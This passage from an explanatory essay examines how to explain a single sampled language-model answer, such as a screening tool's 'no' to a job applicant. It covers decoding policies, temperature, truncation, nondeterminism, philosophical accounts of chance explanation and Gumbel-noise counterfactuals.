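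The Llama probe had an error of 0.11, measured as KL divergence, compared with 0.19 for the Gemma probe and 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Most of the information about the outcome was therefore available from the text, but Llama's activations added some. The evidence is thin because it comes from ten mathematics questions and Gemma is the smaller model. The researchers also tested the probes on held-out tokens, not on new questions, which makes the test easier because neighbouring tokens usually have similar outcome distributions. This helped both probes, so the gap between them is more informative than either score.

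They also tried to change the outcome by editing the model's activations. In one problem, a book that cost 25.00 was sold for 25.75, a profit of 3 percent. The model worked out the cost correctly but then wrote that it would calculate the "loss", and at that token the outcome distribution shifted to a 3 percent loss. Editing the activations before that token could often steer the model to the right answer, but editing them afterwards almost never could. This fits the idea that the model could still reach other answers until it sampled "loss", and mostly could not after that.

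### How people read a set of responses

An explanation of a distribution is useful only if people can understand it. Reif and colleagues interviewed thirteen researchers, who often sampled five to ten responses to see what a prompt produced. The researchers wanted to know what a typical response looked like, how much the responses varied, where they diverged and whether there were outliers. They usually read the responses as raw text, and found long lists overwhelming.

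Reif and colleagues built a tool called GROVE, which merges many responses into one graph. Words that the responses share become a single node, and each response is a line running through the nodes from left to right. In three studies, crowdworkers used both the graph and a plain list:

| Task | Participants | In the paired analysis | Accuracy, graph minus list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets is more diverse | 47 | 36 | +12 points |
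| Answer questions about one set | 44 | 26 | −6 points |
| Find differences between two sets | 40 | 40 | −10 points |

The graph helped people judge the spread of outputs, while the list was better for details, such as which name came up most often or which prompt had probably produced a given sentence. In all three studies, participants preferred the graph for understanding the range of outputs, even though it made them less accurate in two of the studies. A company that shows applicants a picture of the distribution should therefore test what applicants learn from it as well as whether they like it.

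The first result also depends on how the researchers defined diversity. They counted the set sampled at the higher temperature as more diverse, but a temperature difference of 0.1 may not always make a small set more varied.

### Models' descriptions of their own distributions

Asking the model to describe what else it might have said would take much less compute than sampling many answers. Kirchhof and colleagues developed a metric, SelfReflect, to test such descriptions. They take a fresh answer from the model, hide a word, and have a second model guess it twice, once after reading the description and once after reading 50 sampled answers. If the description contains the same information as the samples, the guesses should match.

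They tested 16 open models on factual questions. The baseline was the plain greedy answer, which mentions no alternatives. Asking a model to describe all its possible answers never reduced the error by more than 2 points from a baseline of around 100, and often increased it. For Gemma 3 27B, the error rose from 100 to 113, or to 120 if the model reasoned about the possibilities first. Models trained specifically for reasoning did no better. But sampling 20 answers and having the model summarise them reduced the error by 4 to 8 points for most models.

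A closer analysis of Qwen2.5 72B found that reasoning didn't help because, on 36 percent of questions, the description offered several options although the sampled answers all agreed. A statement from the screening model that it "could also have said yes" is therefore weak evidence that it would have. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may describe themselves better, but sampling answers first and then summarising them already avoids the problem.

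In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to state the distribution instead, it correctly gave 0.7 and 0.3. Across five such tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.03 for descriptions and at least 0.43 for every method that sampled one answer per call.

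However, GPT-4o was describing a distribution that the prompt had specified. In a second experiment, it described how the American public had answered survey questions. Neither was its own output distribution. On the first task, 0.7 and 0.3 would describe GPT-4o's own behaviour badly, since it always chose A. The two findings are therefore compatible, and neither gives a reason to trust a model's account of its own output probabilities.

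### Narrow distributions

One objection to explaining the distribution is that one sample is enough if a model nearly always gives the same answer. GPT-4o's lack of variation supports this objection. When Jang and colleagues had it answer survey questions as various invented people, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57 percent of the person-question pairs. Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess and got Zeus at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. Among the models that Kirchhof and colleagues tested, the share of questions that always got the same answer ranged from 7 percent for the smallest model to 71 percent for Gemma 3 27B.

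Raising the temperature may not help either. For some of GPT-4o's answers, the top two logits differed by about 14. A 70/30 split between them would require a temperature of 14 divided by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

The objection is right that the two explanations nearly coincide in such cases, as they do under greedy decoding. But nobody can tell from one response whether the distribution is narrow. A recorded "no" looks the same whether its probability was 0.3 or 0.999, so finding out requires reading the logits or running the prompt again. Narrowness also can't be assumed, given the range from 7 to 71 percent.

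A narrow distribution of responses may need an explanation, and a single response wouldn't reveal that it is narrow. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 percent of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, but any one of those answers would look random. Jang and colleagues trace the problem largely to instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. In OLMo-2, an open model whose training stages are public, the average distance from the requested distribution grew at every stage of this training, from 0.24 to 0.44. The untuned models were also unreliable samplers, so instruction tuning worsened an existing weakness.

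### Rare outcomes and mixed reasons

Another objection is that nobody can compute the full distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of just 20 tokens. An outcome map avoids most of this difficulty because the analyst needs to estimate only a few probabilities. Rare outcomes are still hard to estimate. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino told the model that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, 50 runs at the highest temperature produced seven different albums, and 300 runs produced eleven. The main proportions had changed little, but four albums had not appeared in the smaller sample. Missing them matters most for safety, since the interviewees considered outliers rare but disproportionately important.

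The hardest objection to answer is that one probability may combine several unrelated reasons. Suppose the screening model reasons before it answers, and 20 percent of all runs reject the applicant because of the employment gap and 10 percent because of a missing certificate. No single reason then explains the 0.3 probability of "no". Effects can also cancel out. If the application lists self-employment since 2024, some runs may treat this as a lack of recent employment and others as a sign of initiative. Deleting that line could leave the probability of "no" at 0.3, even though every run had relied on it.

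The best reply is a finer map that sorts runs by reason as well as by answer, with "no, because of the gap" at 0.2 and "no, because of the certificate" at 0.1. This requires more runs, and someone has to judge which reason each run relied on. It also requires keeping the runs separate. When Reif and colleagues merged responses into a graph, some paths joined the beginning of one response to the end of another and matched no text that the model had written. They solved this by drawing each response as its own continuous line.

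Even with the finer map, the applicant can't learn from the distribution which of the two reasons applied to the recorded run. If the reason was the certificate, an explanation that gives most weight to the employment gap describes the model accurately but gives this applicant the wrong reason.

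## The case for explaining the decoding policy

A language model's answer depends on its decoding policy as well as its weights. The rejected applicant's answer came from a model, a temperature, a truncation rule and possibly a step that picked one of several draft answers. Someone chose each of these or left it at its default. With the same weights and application, the model would have returned "no" less often at a lower temperature and never under greedy decoding. An explanation of the rejection that omits the policy therefore omits one of its causes. Beckers (2025) goes further in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, writing that different settings "effectively correspond to different LLMs".

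Some settings can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes one called logit bias, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token the developer names. Adding 1 to the logit of "no" would raise it from 1.10 to 2.10, above the 1.79 of "yes". The probability of "no" would then be 0.54, against 0.40 for "yes", so even greedy decoding would reject the applicant. An analyst who studied only the weights would find "yes" more likely than "no" and could not explain the rejection.

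### Greedy decoding and the likeliest text

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable response. Suppose every response has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the two possible continuations are equally likely, so the responses A1 and A2 each have probability 0.3. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so B1 has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and B2 has the remaining 0.04. Greedy decoding can't return B1, the most probable response, because it picks the more probable first token, A.

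| Decoding policy | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| T = 0.5, no truncation | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.004 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beam search, width 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the most likely text, B1, less likely. Temperature acts on one token at a time, so it shifts the first choice towards A regardless of what follows. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts and rescaling them would instead raise B1's probability to 0.42. Beam search finds B1 because it keeps several partial texts at each step (two here) and compares the finished texts.

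The most likely text can also differ from the most likely answer. If A1 and A2 are two ways of writing "yes" and B1 says "no", then "yes" has a total probability of 0.6, even though the single most probable text says "no". A majority vote over many samples would return "yes". All these policies use the same weights, and a developer could defend any of them as giving the model's "best" answer.

### Responses that truncation rules out

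In the top-p row of the table, B1 has a probability of exactly zero. At the first step, A alone reaches the threshold of 0.55, so the decoder discards B and every text that begins with it. Similarly, the decoder cannot produce a 300-token text if even one token falls outside the allowed set at its position, however probable the other 299 are.

Truncation can mislead anyone who tries to learn about a model by running it repeatedly. The screening tool's model gives "unsure" a probability of 0.1 for this applicant, but with top-p at 0.85 the tool never gives that answer. Without truncation, the chance of a hundred runs all missing "unsure" would be only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. Someone who ran the truncated tool a hundred times might therefore conclude that the model gives "unsure" almost no probability. A test for memorised training text can fail for the same reason.

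The choice of truncation rule matters as well as its strictness. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, so k = 2 would also exclude "unsure". Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least some fraction of the top token's. With that fraction at 0.1, the cut-off for this application is 0.06 and "unsure" is kept. If a company says only that it "samples with truncation", readers can't tell whether its tool can express doubt.

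### Measured effects of temperature

Temperature has little effect when a model nearly always gives the same answer, but on problems that require several steps, one unlucky token can lead to a wrong answer. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word problem about sports equipment. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, had reached the words "So the cleats cost". The greedy continuation, "20", led to the correct total of 115. When the decoder took "30" instead, the model continued "30 - 20 = 10" and ended at 105.

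They measure this danger with a quantity called sampling risk:

```
risk(x) = R(x) − Σ_v p(v | x) · R(x, v)
```

Let x be the text so far, and let R(x) be 1 if greedy decoding from x reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. R(x, v) is the same quantity after adding the token v, and p is the distribution the decoder samples from. If the right number has probability 0.8 and the only alternative leads to a wrong answer, the risk of sampling an error is 0.2. At temperature T = 2, the probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33, so the risk rises to 0.33. Over five such positions, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of avoiding every error from 0.33 to 0.13.

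Troshin and colleagues computed the risk for 100 solutions to school mathematics problems, at positions where the most likely next token was a whole number. Some positions were much riskier than others, and the risky ones tended to have high entropy. But they used only solutions that greedy decoding had got right, so R(x) was always 1 and the analysis couldn't detect cases where sampling corrects an answer that greedy decoding gets wrong. Their main experiment avoids this limitation by drawing 25 responses to each problem. Accuracy still fell as the temperature rose under every truncation method they compared, and no method was clearly better than the rest.

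A lower temperature may not always be safer. Google strongly recommends that developers keep Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0, because its reasoning is optimised for that setting, and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. This is a vendor's advice and not a measurement, but it conflicts with the results on Llama. Outsiders can't test the effect of temperature on some of the strongest current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra can't run with reasoning off.

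### Why temperature zero is often not repeatable

Users usually request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to zero, and many expect this to give the same response every time. The rounding differences described earlier often prevent it. For example, if a computer keeps only three significant digits, the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. If it adds 4 to 1230, it gets 1234 and stores 1230, and adding another 4 again leaves 1230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1238, and stores 1240.

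Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order would change from one run to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, argues that parallel hardware is mostly not the cause, although many engineers blame it because its thousands of calculations finish in an unpredictable order. The company multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor and got results identical to the last bit. It also points out that no step in computing a language model's logits normally depends on which calculation finishes first.

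The company traces the variation to batch size instead. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and its software divides up the additions in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size, so the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. If every user sent the same requests at the same moments, the server would give the same answers. But no user controls what the others send, so each user sees unpredictable variation. Changing the processor or the software version can also change the result.

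Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per response. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City".

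Both versions are true, so 80 different texts need not mean 80 different outcomes. One prompt can't show how often such splits occur, but they are much more likely in a long response than in a single token. If the screening model first wrote a thousand tokens of reasoning, a near-tie early on could change the rest of that reasoning. Explaining why one applicant received a particular text might then have to include how many other people were using the server.

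Thinking Machines also fixed the problem by rewriting the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 responses were then identical, but the change slowed generation. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some optimisation. The company released the code for use with vLLM, so anyone who runs an open model can now get the same response to a prompt every time at temperature zero, provided the hardware and software stay fixed. Recording the random seed would make sampled responses repeatable too.

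Customers of commercial models can't install such a fix themselves. OpenAI offered a seed setting under which repeated requests "should return the same result", but it never guaranteed this and has since deprecated the setting.

### Whether a short rule can explain anything

A critic may accept all of this and still object that the policy explains little. The rule "Divide the logits by 1 and draw at random" doesn't refer to employment gaps. The company applies it to every applicant, so the weights and the application have to explain why the probability of "no" was 0.3 for this applicant and might be 0.01 for another.

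The critic is right about differences between applicants, but the policy does explain why an application could be rejected at all when the model favours approval two to one. Some policies are also more complex than a short rule. Troshin and colleagues propose one with a trained classifier that uses the model's internal state at each token to determine whether to sample or take the most likely token. The classifier has its own learned weights, which may need explaining as much as the model's do.

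The stronger reply is that a person is responsible for the decoding policy. Someone either chose to have the screening tool sample its answers or never considered the question, and that person can give reasons, accept blame and change the setting. The applicant can reasonably ask why the company left a hiring decision to a random draw, and nobody can find the reason by analyzing the model's weights.

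### Who sets the policy, and who knows it

The model's provider is increasingly responsible for the decoding policy. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, released between April and June 2026, return an error if a developer requests a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. A company that builds a screening tool on one of these models, or on GPT-6 Astra, can't choose greedy decoding, but it still chooses the model, how many times to run each application, and what to do when the answers disagree.

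Providers disclose some of their settings, mostly in documents for developers. Google states the default temperature for Gemini 3, and AWS's *Request and Response* gives a default of 1 for Claude on Amazon's cloud service. *Using GPT-6* lists the settings that developers must remove but doesn't give the values used instead. A job applicant is unlikely to read any of these pages, and they wouldn't show which values a particular employer had chosen for the settings it could still change.

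A provider can also change the sampling step of a model already in use. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes such a change, which the company made to comply with the European Union's AI Act. When several words would fit, a secret key and the preceding few words now determine which one comes next, instead of an ordinary random number. In the dart analogy, the pieces of the segment keep their lengths, but the key helps determine where the dart lands. Anyone with the key can later estimate the likelihood that Claude helped to write a text. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on content or readability.

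Anthropic extended the watermark to Claude Opus 4.7 in November 2026, more than six months after releasing that model. It warns that the watermark may be unreliable on six older models if a developer changes the temperature or truncation. Anthropic announced all of this publicly, but a user who saw only the responses could not have noticed it.

Even the company that runs the screening tool may be wrong about its own policy. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, handles the restriction on Claude Sonnet 5 differently from Anthropic. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that it silently ignores any temperature or truncation setting, so the request still succeeds. A company that requested temperature zero would have a record of greedy decoding for every applicant, even though the tool was sampling.

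An outsider could sometimes detect this by comparing the logged probabilities with the results of repeated runs. The log alone can't reveal the temperature because, as Moslonka and colleagues warn, logged probabilities are usually computed at T = 1. If the log shows "yes" as twice as probable as "no", but "yes" turns up four times as often as "no" in repeated runs, then 2^(1/T) = 4 and T is 0.5. This calculation works only if no truncation or bias interferes, and it requires both the logged probabilities and permission to run the tool many times. An applicant rarely has either, and OpenAI no longer returns those probabilities when GPT-6 models reason.

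## Whether it can be explained why one response came out rather than another

The rejected applicant can learn that the employment gap doubled the probability of "no", that the tool gives "no" in about three runs out of ten, and that the company set it to sample its answers at random. The applicant may still ask why this run gave "no" when "yes" was twice as likely. Philosophers of science have asked the same question about radioactive atoms, which decay at random moments, and they disagree about what an explanation of a chance event can achieve.

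### Improbable outcomes

Much of the debate goes back to Carl Hempel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* credits him with the most influential version of the *deductive-nomological* model, in which one explains an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts. Nobody can deduce a chance event this way, so for those Hempel asked for laws and facts that make the event highly probable, so that anyone who knew them could have expected it.

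A "no" with probability 0.3 fails this test, and a "yes" with probability 0.6 hardly passes it, so Hempel's model leaves every answer to this application unexplained. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, objects with the example of a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black. Hempel can explain why the wheel stopped on red, but not why it stopped on black or at any particular red stop, although it has to stop somewhere. Long responses raise the same difficulty, because a language model may be almost certain to end its response with "yes" while each possible text has a tiny probability.

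Richard Jeffrey held that every outcome of a random process has the same explanation, which is that the process is random and follows a particular law. On this view, two people with identical applications should receive the same explanation even if one got "yes" and the other "no". Jeffrey made an exception for outcomes so probable that people can treat them as certain, and he thought Hempel had explained those correctly. Railton rejects the exception because, if understanding the process explains a result with probability 0.3, it explains one with probability 0.999 in the same way.

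Wesley Salmon also dropped the requirement that the outcome be highly probable. In his *statistical-relevance* model, an explanation lists the factors that change the outcome's probability. The employment gap qualifies because it raised the probability of "no" from 0.15 to 0.3. Attribution methods that delete one line at a time test for such factors.

### Railton's chance mechanism

Railton's own account starts with an atom of uranium-238. Such atoms last 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance that a given one decays in the next second is minute. When one does decay, Railton explains it by deriving from quantum theory a law that gives every such atom a definite probability of decay, showing that this atom falls under the law, and adding in parentheses that it did decay. This explains how the decay was possible and how improbable it was. It doesn't explain why the atom had to decay, and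 Railton thinks it shouldn't, because the decay wasn't necessary.

For the screening tool, the explanation would go like this:

1. At T = 1 without truncation, logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 give the second token a probability of 0.3.
2. For this application, the network computed those logits for "yes", "no" and "unsure".
3. "No" therefore had a probability of 0.3.
4. (And "no" came out.)

Railton would want more, because he also asks for the mechanism behind a law. If we say that falling air pressure brings bad weather, we give a cause but don't explain how it produces the weather. Step 2 has the same gap until someone shows how the network computed the logits from the application.

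The remark in parentheses is useful when the model reasons before it answers, because the next explanation can start from the fact it states. In the earlier example, "The applicant has" could continue with "been" or "strong". "Been" had a probability of 0.5, and it came out. Given "been", the response had a probability of 0.5 of ending in "no", and it did.

However, Railton's account covers only truly random processes, and most sampling software isn't truly random. Beckers points out that almost all computers rely on pseudo-random number generators, which are deterministic procedures that turn a starting number, called a seed, into numbers that look random. The seed may come from something as incidental as the time of day. Railton writes that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance," so he would want the explanation to cite the seed, from which anyone with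 the code could deduce the "no".

That seems too strict for a hiring decision. The seed has nothing to do with the applicant, and the 0.3 captures everything that the application, the model and the settings contributed to the answer. If the company drew its random numbers from radioactive decay instead, Railton's account would apply, but the applicant would understand the rejection no better.

### "Why" and "why rather than"

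Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. A contrastive question asks why one event happened rather than another, and a good answer has to cite a cause that would not also have been a cause of the alternative. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford, because it would equally have been a cause of going to Oxford.

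We can explain why a chance event happened by citing its causes, but not why it happened rather than an alternative, because the causal history would be the same either way. Lewis adds that this holds whatever the probabilities are. Even if a model had a 0.99 probability of answering "yes" and did so, nobody could explain why it answered "yes" rather than "no".

The employment gap is therefore a good answer to "Why did I get a 'no'?" but not to "Why did I get a 'no' rather than a 'yes'?", because the gap, the model and the settings would all have been the same if the response had been "yes". However, if another applicant had only a 0.04 chance of "no", differences between the two applications explain why this applicant's chance was 0.3.

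With a pseudo-random generator, the histories of "no" and "yes" do differ. For example, the number drawn might have been 0.7, when "yes" needed one below 0.6. This truthfully answers the contrastive question, but few applicants would care about it, and Lewis says an explanation can be unsatisfactory because it doesn't give people the sort of information they want. He also counts negative information as explanatory, for example that a CIA man's presence at a sudden death was a coincidence. The company could tell the applicant that nothing in the application decided between "no" and "yes". The applicant would then know that the same application, sent again, would have a 60 percent chance of a "yes".

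Percival (1999) argues in *The Explanation of Chance Events* that Lewis's distinction doesn't remove the whole difficulty, because even a chance event with a substantial explanation happens for no reason, in one sense, if its chance was already fixed at some earlier time. For a one-token answer, the chance is fixed once the network has computed the logits. When the model reasons first, we can explain more of the outcome. "No" came out partly because the model wrote "been" rather than "strong", and after "strong" the chance of "no" would have been only 0.1. But "been" and "strong" were equally likely, so this only moves the unexplained choice to an earlier word.

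### Holding the random draws fixed

One can also ask what a single run would have produced from a different prompt. For example, would this run have produced "yes" if the applicant had left out the line about the employment gap? Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, distinguish this from asking what the model does when it receives the shorter application. Anyone can answer the second question by running the tool again, but the first is about the recorded run, so something from that run must stay the same. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues keep the random draws, as do Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), who developed the idea independently in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*.

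Both use the *Gumbel-max trick*, a way of sampling that separates the model's probabilities from the randomness. The sampler gives each token v its own random number r_v between 0 and 1, converts it into a noise value g_v, adds that to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the largest sum:

```
g_v = −ln(−ln r_v)
next token = the v with the largest ln p(v) + g_v
```

This conversion produces noise with a *Gumbel distribution*, which makes the chance of choosing each token exactly equal to its probability, p(v). It is equivalent to giving every token an alarm clock that may ring at any moment, with an average wait of 1/p(v), and choosing the token whose clock rings first. More probable tokens have clocks that tend to ring sooner, and the chance that a given token's clock rings first is p(v). The sum in the formula is minus the logarithm of the ringing time, so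 the token whose clock rings first has the largest sum.

Suppose the noise in the recorded run was 0.1 for "yes", 1.5 for "no" and 0.2 for "unsure". The table shows the sums for the original application and for two altered versions, with the noise unchanged.

| Probabilities of "yes", "no", "unsure" | Sum for "yes" | Sum for "no" | Sum for "unsure" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (original) | −0.41 | 0.30 | −2.10 | "no" |
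| 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | −0.33 | 0.11 | −2.10 | "no" |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | −0.12 | −0.40 | −2.80 | "yes" |

The noise added to "no" was 1.4 higher than the noise added to "yes", so "yes" is chosen only if it is more than e^1.4, or about four, times as probable as "no". It was twice as probable in the original, 2.6 times in the first altered version and 5.3 times in the second. The applicant can therefore be told definitely that the larger change would have helped on this occasion and the smaller one would not.

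Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on two open models with 8 billion parameters. They changed one token in each of 2,000 answers, twice over, and had the models rewrite the rest. The new text stayed closer to the original when the models reused the original noise than when they drew new noise. In one story, the researchers changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve and reused the noise. The story continued word for word for a while, but it ended with Maeve reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra had lost everything in the original. Because the noise was the same, the new name must have caused the different ending.

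Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of editing a model. They edited GPT2-XL, an old open model, to place the Louvre in Rome. The original model had written that the Louvre was established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre. With the same noise, the edited model wrote that it was established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. An ideal edit would have changed only the city. But each noise value belongs to a position in the text, so once one version has an extra word, the same noise acts on different choices. Later differences are therefore weaker evidence of the edit's effects than the first few.

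### Different samplers, different counterfactuals

The screening tool's log contains "no" and perhaps its probability, but probably not the noise. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token so that they can recreate the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues use a method called *hindsight Gumbel sampling* to draw noise values that could have produced the text. They draw a winning sum for the recorded token, draw a lower sum for every other token, and subtract the log-probabilities to get one set of noise values. Repeating this gives other sets. Across all noise that selects "no" for the original application, the tool still outputs "no" with probability 0.83 after the smaller change and 0.50 after the larger one.

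These figures depend on the sampler. The dart method described earlier gives the same probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with a single random number. If the segment runs "yes", "no", "unsure", the dart that produced the recorded "no" landed between 0.6 and 0.9. After the larger change, "yes" extends to 0.8, so two thirds of the darts in that range would hit "yes". If the segment runs "yes", "unsure", "no", the dart landed between 0.7 and 1, and only one third would. With Gumbel noise the figure is one half. No number of ordinary runs could reveal which sampler the company uses, because for every application all three give each answer with the same probability.

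Both research groups acknowledge that the answer depends on how one models the sampler. Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise partly because it fits a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that PyTorch, a common software library for running models, uses Gumbel-max by default. This provides a more practical defence, because Gumbel noise describes what the software did in any tool that samples this way.

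Chatzi and colleagues choose it mainly because it guarantees *counterfactual stability*. Let p be the probabilities for the original prompt and p* those for the altered one. Stability means that another token t′ can replace the recorded token t only if its probability has changed more favourably:

```
p*(t′) / p(t′)  >  p*(t) / p(t)
```

The larger change halves the probabilities of both "no" and "unsure", so stability rules out a switch from "no" to "unsure". The dart method can still produce one. If the segment is ordered "yes", "unsure", "no", one sixth of the possible darts would switch from "no" to "unsure". Top-p truncation can also break the stability guarantee for Gumbel noise, although the rewritten texts in Chatzi and colleagues' tests still stayed closer to the originals.

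### Beckers's fresh run

In September 2025, Beckers argued that this machinery is hardly needed, because one can find out what the model would have said to another prompt by giving it that prompt. If the answers vary, the counterfactual is a set of probabilities. For the smaller change, the model might have said "yes" with probability 0.65, "no" with 0.25 and "unsure" with 0.10, and the recorded "no" does not change these figures. Beckers calls this the *simple semantics*.

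Beckers models each token as truly random because samplers are designed to pick tokens at random and use pseudo-random generators only because computers are deterministic. On this assumption, a recorded answer does not constrain what would follow a different prompt, because every token in the answer depends on the whole prompt.

Beckers also considers a literal model that includes the generator and its seed. If the seed is the time of execution, what the tool would have said to another prompt could depend on whether it ran on Tuesday or Wednesday. He concludes that a literal model is useful only for studying that exact implementation. In his view, the Gumbel approach is neither literal nor faithful to the intended design, because it replaces a model's sampler with a more convenient one and treats the result as the same model.

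The simple semantics is also more practical because it requires only permission to run the tool, whereas fixed-noise methods need the token probabilities and, usually, control over the sampler.

However, a fresh run can make a change seem to matter when it has no effect. Suppose the applicant had only added a comma, and the probabilities had stayed the same. A fresh run would give something other than "no" with probability 0.7, which could suggest that the comma helped. With the noise fixed, the answer stays "no". Comparing the fresh run with the original probabilities avoids this mistake, because they already gave a 0.7 chance of another answer. By this comparison, the comma has no effect, the smaller change adds 0.05 to that chance, and the larger one adds 0.15. These are sound measures of how the changes affect the distribution, but they don't measure anything specific to the recorded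 run.

### Why stability can get in the way

A *counterfactual explanation* names a small change to the input that would have led to a clearly different output. For example, someone might be told that the tool would probably have said "yes" without the line about the employment gap. Beckers objects that stability makes such explanations unnecessarily hard to find, because it favours alternatives in which the answer stays the same.

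In his extreme example, two different prompts each make a model pick a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability, and it picks 1 after the first prompt. Stability implies it would certainly have picked 1 after the second prompt too, whereas a fresh run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. More generally, *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that token-level counterfactuals with Gumbel noise always make the observed token more probable than a fresh run would.

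Beckers shows that one can impose stability without any noise, by taking the fresh-run probabilities, removing the answers that stability rules out, and rescaling the rest. For the screening tool, this gives the following probabilities that the answer would still have been "no":

| Altered application | Gumbel noise inferred from the "no" | Stability without noise | Fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
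| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Stability alone barely changes the fresh-run figures, so most of the shift towards "no" comes from the choice of Gumbel noise. This supports Beckers's complaint that the method adds assumptions beyond stability without a clear reason. A defender can reply that the method is meant to produce this shift, because someone asking about this run wants to keep its random draws fixed, and those draws favoured "no".

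### Comparing models with shared noise

The strongest practical case for shared noise is that it helps compare models, a use Beckers also accepts. Corvelo Benz and colleagues imagine an evaluator who compares two models without knowing that they are identical copies. If the copies use separate random draws, they will sometimes give different answers, and the evaluator may need many runs to conclude that they are equally good. If they use the same draws, they give the same answers every time.

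The same idea helps with models that are similar but not identical. Suppose two models answer a true-or-false question correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. The evaluator estimates the difference by averaging the difference in their scores over many runs. With separate noise, the variance of the difference in each run is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With shared noise and a stable sampler, the better model is right whenever the worse one is, and also in another tenth of the runs. The variance falls to 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09, so the evaluator needs only a fifth as many runs for the same precision. An evaluator with access to the probabilities could skip sampling for one-token answers like these, but this shortcut is not available for longer answers.

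Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that comparing Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions took 40 percent fewer samples for the same error. The saving reached 75 percent for more similar models and was close to zero for very different ones. If the models share a vocabulary, using the same random seed for each is enough to get this saving, and it adds no overhead.

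Shared noise leaves the expected difference in accuracy unchanged, but it can change a ranking based on how often each model beats the others. They give an example with three models and two prompts. The first two columns show each model's probability of giving the answer that users prefer.

| Model | First prompt | Second prompt | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
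| m₁ | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| m₂ | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| m₃ | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

With separate noise, m₃ ranks first and m₁ last, but with shared noise m₁ ranks first. m₁ also has the highest average probability of giving the preferred answer across the two prompts, at 0.70. With separate noise, a worse model wins whenever it happens to sample a good answer and its rival samples a bad one, and a win rate counts those wins without subtracting the losses. Subtracting them would produce the same ranking with both kinds of noise, so the difference in rankings is due as much to the scoring rule as to the noise.

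A similar change appeared when GPT-4o judged six Llama models' answers to 500 questions. The 8-billion-parameter model tied for first with a compressed version of itself under separate noise, but came first alone under shared noise.

The bias that concerns Beckers is an advantage in other uses, where the new text only needs to be similar to the original. For example, a user who likes most of a response may want to change one word and keep the rest as close to the original as possible. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) generates alternative versions of student writing and uses recovered noise to control how closely a new text resembles a reference text.

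### What evidence could settle

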